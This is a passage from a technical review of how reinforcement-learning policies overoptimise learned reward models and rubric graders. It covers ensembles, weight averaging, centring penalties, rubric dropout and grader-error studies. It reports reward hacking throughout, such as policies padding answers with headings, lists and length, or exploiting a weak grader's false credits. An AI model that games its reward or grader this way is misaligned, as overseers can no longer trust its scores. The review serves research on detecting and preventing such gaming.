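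These correlations are hard to compare between datasets, partly because 72% of the biomedical segments contained no errors, against 45% in the WMT data. Zouhar and colleagues therefore compared each metric with simple formulas such as BLEU, which count matching words or characters and are not trained on human ratings. The fine-tuned metrics had a much smaller advantage over these formulas on biomedical text than on WMT text, and sometimes did worse than the formulas. Metrics that use a pretrained language model but no human ratings showed no such drop.

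This suggests that the weakness comes from the ratings, and further experiments with COMET support this. The gap between domains appeared at every stage of fine-tuning, so COMET had not started out accurate on biomedical text and then become worse. Training the underlying language model on more biomedical text improved a metric that used the model directly, but did not improve COMET.

Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings raised COMET's correlation on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313. With 6,000, it reached 0.328, so nearly two-thirds of the gain came from the first thousand.

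COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text. An evaluator that loses accuracy on unfamiliar data may be better than any available substitute, just as the learned reward for summaries was better than ROUGE. Zouhar and colleagues tested only one new domain, so the size of the drop in other domains is unknown.

### Does accuracy on fixed data predict the trained policy?

Engineers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and checked whether its scores predicted anything useful. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, a reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely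 to have trained on them.

Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling from an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Over seven sets of tasks, the benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the selected answers. Best-of-16 is a mild form of optimisation that moves only 1.8 nats from the reference policy, and choosing the best of 16 ordinary answers is much like the benchmark's task of choosing the best of four.

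They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before this training. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tasks, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the last column.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
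| Same family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the reward models that the researchers had deliberately spoilt. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but the policies' scores after PPO spanned only 1.2. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16, but PPO against it left the policy at 54.5, almost where it had started. Across the 14 reward models trained on correct labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7.

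That negative figure comes mostly from the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the policy but went through different later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same family as the policy and be trained on similar prompts. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap, and nobody has yet explained why the family matters so much. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they show roughly where each policy peaked, not how far it would have fallen with more training.

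Other studies also found that a reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of how well a policy trained with it performs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results among the top reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak link between accuracy and policy performance, which could weaken further when the accuracy test and the policy evaluation used different prompts.

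Accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models of known accuracy, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. It also recorded how much each reward model's scores varied across the policy's answers. According to Malik and colleagues' summary of the finding, this variance, as well as accuracy, affects the result of training.

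An accuracy test can miss a reward model whose training signal is too weak. Suppose two reward models rank every pair correctly, but one scores good answers a whole point above bad ones and the other only 0.01 above. Both are 100% accurate. The study used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The second reward model would give it a signal 100 times weaker, and even a modest KL penalty would outweigh that signal, so the policy would barely learn. This failure is different from reward hacking, which an accuracy test also misses.

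*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models, including the one ranked first on RewardBench 2, can score meaningless text above sensible reference answers. This text had been optimised to score highly. Random text scored low, so a fixed test set of random nonsense would have missed the failure.

### Centring the scores

Several groups have tried to make a single reward model more robust by changing how it is trained. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of their inputs and found that a model trained with an added regularisation term lost less accuracy than a standard one, except on safety questions. The regularised model also led to better outputs, according to a language-model judge. Three other changes have been tested more fully, in each case including reinforcement learning against the modified reward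 model. Larger reward models or language models, not people, judged the main results.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute overoptimisation mainly to the features from which the reward model computes its score. An input with unusually large feature values can get an extreme score. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two answers' scores widens, and Hong and colleagues found that training on it makes the overall size of the features vary too much between inputs.

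One remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the reward model when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss alone is the same for a pair scored 20 and 18 as for a pair scored 1 and −1, but the penalty favours the second pair. It discourages the reward model from giving both answers very high scores, but doesn't directly limit the gap between them, since 10 and −10 also sum to zero.

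To test this, Hong and colleagues used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. They sorted the test data into four kinds by whether the prompts had appeared in training and whether the answers came from the same language models as the training answers. The regularised reward models were more robust than the alternatives on all four. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, accuracy rose by more than 5%.

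Policies trained against the regularised reward models also scored higher with the gold model. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RLOO, the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 became 40% shorter while its win rate rose by 7%. The shorter answers suggest that, without the penalty, the reward model gave long answers too much reward.

The benefit may depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tried a related penalty that centres each pair's two scores on zero, at weights from 0 to 0.1. Its default training leaves the penalty out.

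### Learning ratings and comparisons together

A comparison records which answer is better but not why. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added ratings of single answers for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Their reward model has one shared network with two output layers. One layer learns the usual score from comparisons, and the other learns to predict the ratings using a squared-error loss. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

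Training on ratings of single answers can lead the network to represent features that cancel out when two answers are compared. But these ratings affect the main score only through the shared network.

In the main test, 2-billion-parameter reward models learned from one collection of comparisons, and a policy trained on prompts from another. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of the second collection supplied the gold score. With joint training, the gold score kept rising under PPO and under best-of-n up to n = 405, or 5 nats. The gold score fell under best-of-n with one earlier defence, a reward model also trained to generate text, and under PPO with another, a reward model that scored quality and length separately.

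Training the two parts as separate reward models and averaging their scores worked less well. Under best-of-n, the average did worse than an ordinary reward model because the model trained on ratings was weak and made the average worse.

When Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 7-billion-parameter reward models, even the ordinary one showed no clear overoptimisation. Joint training still gave higher gold scores.

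Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose as well. With 40,000 comparisons, the 2-billion-parameter reward model went from 64.2% to 71.0%, and with 400,000, it went from 68.2% to 72.8%. The best rival methods, which used no attribute ratings, reached 69.5% and 71.5%, so some of the advantage may come from those ratings.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that a high main score guarantees an average predicted rating of at least c × score − ε, for some constants c and ε. This is weaker than it sounds because the theorem doesn't show that ε is small. They assume that the features are bounded, so some ε would satisfy the inequality for almost any two output layers. The theorem also relates two outputs of the reward model to each other, and both could be wrong about the same answer.

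### Updating the reward model from the policy's hidden states

Fresh human labels keep a reward model up to date with its policy, but they are expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to get some of the benefit without them. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the internal values the policy computes as it processes an answer. A small added module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the answer, and the hidden states' influence grows during training.

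After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new preferred and rejected pair. It then retrains only the added module and the final scoring layer, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole reward model. A second loss term favours scores in which one answer stands out from the others, because the policy's answers become more alike during training.

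The table gives win rates after training with RLOO. The win rates for the two chat policies come from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for length.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 3B, chat | Llama 3 8B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Only the scoring layer retrained | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, although it had received no new human labels. As the middle row shows, retraining on the reward model's own verdicts without the hidden states made the summaries considerably worse.

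R2M still takes its labels from the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates an answer, that answer can become the preferred one in a new training pair, and the update then reinforces the mistake. Human annotators relabelling the same answer would mark it down. Using the hidden states may correct some errors before the labels are fixed, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

R2M also let the policies move further from the reference policy than the frozen reward model did. Huang, Xia and colleagues take the higher win rates as evidence that this happened without overoptimisation. A win rate at the end of training shows that one policy is better than another, but not whether either was better earlier in training. Checking that would require gold scores at several points during the run, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

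## Combining several reward models

The energy score makes badly overrated answers look familiar. Disagreement among several reward models does not have this flaw built in, because their scores for an answer can differ whether those scores are high or low. A group of models used this way is called an ensemble, and each model is a member. Christiano and colleagues already used an ensemble when they introduced the method of learning rewards from clips, averaging several reward models in their Atari experiments.

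### Why separately trained models disagree

The reward models in an ensemble usually train on the same comparisons but from different random seeds. Training makes their scores more alike on answers similar to those in the comparisons. On other answers, the scores depend partly on each model's initial weights and the order in which it saw the data.

Suppose the two answers in each training pair never differ in their use of numbered lists, so each reward model roughly keeps its initial weight for that feature. If three models start with weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, they agree on answers without lists, and their scores differ by up to one point when the feature's value is 1 and by up to ten points when it is 10. Their disagreement therefore grows as answers become more unusual. But if all three start with a weight of 0.5, they agree on every answer, even though the training data don't support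 their scores for lists.

Each reward model in an ensemble has an error with two parts, one shared by all the models and one specific to that model. If the specific parts are independent with variance v, averaging k models reduces the variance from these parts to v/k but leaves the shared error unchanged. The variance among the models' scores estimates v but does not measure the shared error.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

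Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the members' scores r₁, …, r_k into one proxy score:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance penalty = mean − λ × average of (rᵢ − mean)²

The positive number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The table applies the rules to three answers, using λ = 0.5. The familiar answer is good, and the members score it about right. Answers A and B are both poor, but one member overrates A and all three overrate B.

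| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar A | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar B | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Between the familiar answer and A, the mean picks A, because one large error outweighs two low scores. The minimum rejects A, as does the variance penalty with any λ above 0.06. When B is also available, every rule picks it. The members disagree no more about B than about the familiar answer, so no value of λ would make the variance penalty reject B.

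### Five members against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in the gold-model experiment described earlier, with both clean and noisy labels. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same comparisons for 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the initial weights of the scoring layer.

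Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, none of the three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) led to overoptimisation, and final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%. Only the mean led to overoptimisation in that case.

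Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it on their own. Adding the small KL penalty mentioned earlier (0.01) prevented it without a notable loss of performance. With noisy labels, the mean gave its best final result with a penalty of 0.1. The conservative rules matched or beat a single reward model at every penalty strength.

These gains persisted when Coste and colleagues varied the amount of data or used reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy. An ensemble can therefore add to the benefit of a larger reward model. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member usually made little difference.

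Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The rise under the mean suggests that the policy was finding answers that only some members overrated. The small rise under the penalty is weaker evidence of improvement than the gold scores, because that policy was trained to keep disagreement low and could do so by moving towards answers like B.

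### Different pretraining, same mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. They describe reward modelling as underspecified, meaning that training can produce models that perform alike on held-out data but differently on unfamiliar data.

To measure this, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

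Within each group of 25 reward models, held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on Reddit summaries and assistant answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. When one model picked a response, models with the same pretraining seed also tended to overrate it, while those with other seeds scored it significantly lower. This gap remained at the largest model size. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, as in Coste and colleagues' work, therefore share much of their error.

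Eisenstein and colleagues had to make the scores comparable before combining them, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of each member's scale. If one member's scores are all five points lower than the others', the minimum will always be that member's score, and the ensemble will act as a single model. They therefore added a small centring penalty, like those in the previous section.

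They then compared five-model ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ones whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n sampling of Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, averaging over the ensemble with different pretraining seeds gave a win rate of 90% against the reference policy, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for an average single model. The judge was a T5-XXL model (about 11 billion parameters) fine-tuned on the same preference data.

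The T5-XXL judge may share the ensemble members' errors because it was trained on the same preference data, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data, to compare answers. Ensembles again beat single models. Varied pretraining gave a significant advantage on Reddit summaries, but not on assistant answers. Under PPO, the PaLM 2 comparisons showed more reward hacking than the T5-XXL ones did, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can understate it.

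The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. For the news summaries, where the reward measured only factual consistency, ensembles helped little, and varying the members' pretraining made almost no difference.

Even the ensembles with varied pretraining passed errors like B on to the policy. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the preference data. After PPO, they made up roughly half the answers from the policy trained on the ensemble and from the policies trained on three of its five individual members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the post, although people had only slightly favoured length and copying in the preference data.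 News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims leaves fewer chances for error.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong way.

They are less optimistic than Coste and colleagues, and the source of the labels may be one reason. In the gold-model experiments, any bias towards long answers in the gold model counts as correct, and randomly flipped labels favour no particular feature. Human comparisons, however, contain consistent biases that every member of the ensemble can learn and amplify.

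### Averaging weights instead of scores

Using an ensemble of five reward models means storing and running all five. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging each weight across the members to form a single network. Engineers still have to fine-tune every member, but scoring an answer takes no more compute than with one reward model.

The members' weights can be averaged because all the members start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough that the averaged model is about as accurate as they are. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network. Ramé and colleagues vary the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and starting fine-tuning checkpoint across members.

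A simplified model shows how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. Suppose each training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. Averaging many members' scores gives that feature an influence proportional to p. Averaging their weights makes its influence proportional to p², because the feature is scaled by p in both the averaged network and the averaged scoring layer. A feature learned in 90% of runs then outweighs one learned in 20% by about 20 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 for averaged scores. Weight averaging therefore suppresses quirks of individual runs, but a bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence.

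Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than the average of the models' scores did, and was more accurate on summaries from other policies. The improvement was small. In the example they plot, all the accuracies on those summaries are within about one percentage point of each other.

The effect on trained policies was larger. A policy trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on the best single reward model. The judge was the language model that had supplied the training labels, so the result doesn't show how people would judge the summaries. Averaging ten models delayed the decline but did not raise the peak. To limit computation, Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two models. It did worse than weight averaging with two, but they did not compare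 the two methods on larger ensembles.

The single network provides no measure of disagreement, so engineers cannot penalise uncertain answers. The method also requires all members to share the same pretraining, which rules out differences in pretraining, the most useful source of variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the average probably will too.

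### How strong should the penalty be?

Coste and colleagues treated λ as a free setting and found that most reasonable values worked. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can change how much each member counts in order to lower the average score, but pays τ for every nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The opponent does best by weighting each member in proportion to e^(−r/τ), and the resulting total is

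cautious score = −τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ))

When τ is very large, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ).

For answer A at τ = 0.5, the member that gave 3.0 keeps only 0.2% of the weight, and the cautious score is 0.35. The variance penalty gives −0.71, although no member scored A below 0.1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members can justify a value below the lowest member's score. The normal approximation is inaccurate here because A's scores are so skewed.

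Hahami and colleagues propose setting τ to the strength of the KL penalty, so that λ no longer has to be chosen. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, which is 100 times the value they used for best-of-n and would lower A's score to about −89. Hahami and colleagues also allow τ and the KL penalty to be set separately, and suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test the proposed default in training runs.

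Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance. For normally distributed scores, the typical relative error of the estimate from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), or 71% with five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

Reversing the signs in the formula gives a rule that raises the scores of uncertain answers, and Hahami and colleagues derive this version from a Bayesian argument. The case for lowering those scores therefore depends on the fact that optimisation favours overrated answers, not on uncertainty alone.

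### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Much recent work tries to estimate uncertainty without training several full reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) surveys the options. Engineers can train several small scoring heads on one pretrained network, or several low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights inside it. They can also run one model repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random units each time.

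Ensemble members that need less compute have more in common. Heads on a frozen network all receive the same features, so none can detect a difference that those features omit. Adapters can change the features. This may be why *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found them more effective than linear heads against reward hacking. *UMM-RM* itself proposes a reward model built from several expert subnetworks that are later merged into one.

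A single reward model can also estimate the uncertainty of its score. In the Bayesian version, the final layer has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. If z is the list of features for an answer and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights, the variance of the score is zᵀΣz. The variance is large when the answer has an unusual value for a feature whose weight the comparisons left undetermined, even if an ensemble's members would all have started with the same weight for that feature. It can't distinguish a bad answer from a good one when the network gives both the same features.

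*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) treats full ensembles as too computationally demanding for large language models. Its single reward model predicts quantiles of the reward and uses conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data. Policy training then uses these uncertainty estimates. A standard conformal guarantee assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which stops being true as training changes the policy's answers.

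*RewardUQ* compares several ensemble and Bayesian methods by how often they are right and how often confidently wrong. It counts a ranking as confident when the two answers' score intervals do not overlap. In the three-member example, with intervals one standard deviation either side of the mean, ranking A above the familiar answer would be an unconfident mistake and ranking B above it a confident one. The reward model's size and the model it was trained from affected the results most, and *RewardUQ* suggests starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. It evaluates only the estimates, not policies trained with them.

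### Have the early conclusions held up?

The evidence that cautious ensembles reduce overoptimisation is stronger than the evidence that they eliminate it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that lowering the reward when ensemble members or human annotators disagree reduced incidents of reward hacking by 93.6%. That figure comes from small grid worlds, so it is weak evidence about language models. Hahami and colleagues still list failures shared across members among the limits of ensembles, and note that using the members' minimum score can work worse than using their mean when members are few or highly correlated.

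*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that train first on fixed data and then on new answers scored by an ensemble of three reward models. Each reward model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on a different random resample of the data. Keeping the policy closer to the reference policy in the first stage could amplify reward hacking in the second. This does not contradict Coste and colleagues, because the method restricts the policy rather than penalising disagreement between reward models. But it is evidence against assuming that a conservative first stage makes later optimisation safe.

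In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an ensemble trained on the same comparisons cannot raise the maximum achievable gain. An ensemble can still bring a policy closer to that maximum by preventing a decline. The model also omits what reward models learn in pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining was the source of the most useful variety among ensemble members.

New labels add information that recombining the same scores cannot, and disagreement between the reward models can help to choose which answers people should label. An answer that only one model scores too high would be sent to the labellers, and the next round of training would lower that score. This method would miss an answer that all the models score too high, so some of the labelling budget has to go to answers on which they agree, especially those with the highest scores.

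## Language models as graders: rubrics and answer checkers

The reward models described so far output a score without an explanation. Engineers can instead give a language model the policy's answer and written instructions for judging it, then convert the verdict into a reward. They may first fine-tune this language model, called the grader, on example verdicts, or rely on the instructions alone. Either way, the grader is a learned evaluator because its judgment comes from training on examples, even if none of them came from the task it grades.

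### From verdict to reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for the answer to one prompt, each with a weight. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, includes a prompt about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the answer to state that the injury is most common between the ages of 1 and 4. Another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a third requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. If all the weights were equal, an answer that met 12 of the 16 criteria would score 0.75.

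An answer checker receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and checks only whether the two answers agree. The reward is 1 if the checker outputs yes and 0 if it outputs no.

Engineers can read and edit a rubric, and see which criteria an answer passed. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a rubric reward can fail. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. The example rubric has the second weakness, since an answer can repeat synonyms without becoming more useful.

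### Rising rubric scores, falling quality

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured how far a policy's rubric score can drift from a better grader's judgment. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in two subjects, and tested each on prompts from a different source or outside the training set:

- Medicine: training on RubricHub's medical prompts, whose rubrics average about 30 criteria, and testing on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health prompts with rubrics written by physicians.
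- Science: training on 29,418 RubricHub prompts, and testing on 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a set of research questions, that did not occur in the training data.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, it also graded the policy's test answers, which gave the proxy score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers for the gold score. Claude's tokens cost 20 times as much, so grading every training answer with it would have been too expensive.

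In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold and proxy scores first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. These overoptimisation curves resemble those of Gao and colleagues, with a rubric in place of a trained reward model.

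Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy criteria about structure without adding content. In science, every answer from this stage reached the length limit.

The gold grader is also a language model and makes mistakes. A constant bias in its scores would shift the gold curve up or down, so it could not make the curve fall while the proxy rose. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover errors that change as the policy changes. The 2026 paper *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids some of this uncertainty by planting known biases in a grader, so the experimenters know in advance which errors a policy could exploit.

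### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm compares their rewards with one another, so all 16 are scored with the same reduced rubric. Tests always use the full rubric. The method needs no extra grading, because the grader judges every criterion in a single call and the verdicts on the removed criteria are left out of the reward.

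Randomly dropping criteria from the rubric during training is an idea taken from dropout in neural networks, which keeps a network from depending on any single unit. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary gains reward for good organisation at every step if the rubric is fixed, but with dropout it gains this reward only when the organisation criterion has not been dropped.

However, dropout doesn't make the shortcut less rewarding relative to other improvements, because it hides the other criteria just as often. Suppose one answer beats the average of its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues argue, as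 an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this extra noise slows learning that depends on a single criterion.

The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent, and the highest gold score the run without dropout reached at any point.

| Subject | Parameters (billions) | Peak without dropout | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
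| Medicine | 8 | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one of the two dropout rates improved the late gold score in every row, but neither was consistently better. The largest gain was 7 points, in science with the largest model. Even there, with half the criteria dropped, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak, about three-quarters of the 21.5-point fall without dropout.

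Dropout had little effect on the peak. In every row, the policy without dropout was better at its peak than the dropout policies were on average in the later period. An engineer who can get gold scores regularly would therefore do better to stop at the peak, and dropout is more useful when the peak can't be located.

The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they repeated the 50% run with the 4-billion-parameter model. The first run averaged 26.2% and the second 23.1%, which is almost the same as without dropout. That 3.1-point difference is larger than any medical gain in the table. The science gains for the two larger models are big enough to be more convincing, but they also need repeating.

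In tests of a wider range of rates on the medical task, dropout rates from 20% to 50% improved results, while a rate of 60% caused a loss of half a point. Yang and colleagues expected dropout to fail once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. The half-point loss is too small to confirm this, given how much repeated runs differ.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, so the requirement still earns reward the other 75%. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points above ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. But the 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, compares the later of two runs of each method. In the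 earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2% against 25.1%.

### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

A better grader might be a more direct remedy than a noisier rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Before training, they compared each grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of three leading models from different companies. The weak grader agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92% in both subjects.

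At regular points in training, they calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader to about the same extent as the smaller policy did.

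The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, for a claim the answer never stated, or for a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Optimisation made these errors more common without uncovering new kinds, so labelling a sample of early answers would probably have revealed most kinds in advance. This makes the failure easier to anticipate than one that appears only in answers far from the training data.

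The rubrics were still flawed even with the stronger grader. In the medical run with that grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

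Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only about 9% depended on the truth of a claim or the absence of a fault. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways in which it might mislead or ramble. As training progressed, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and people might not share the panel's preferences, but it fits the long, template-like answers that Yang and colleagues saw. Yang and colleagues' gold score may also have understated the decline in quality, because a gold grader that works from a rubric can't detect faults that the rubric omits.

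Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to find the peak without a stronger grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probability that the policy gives these answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's rubric score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak grader, the training score did not reveal the peak, because it was still rising at or near the end. The measure can't show that a rubric is incomplete, since it only tracks how well the policy has absorbed the rubric.

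### Checking answers to questions

Learned answer checkers are older than rubric rewards. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one for GSM8K, their set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. For a new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one that the checker scored highest. The checker scored solutions without a reference answer.

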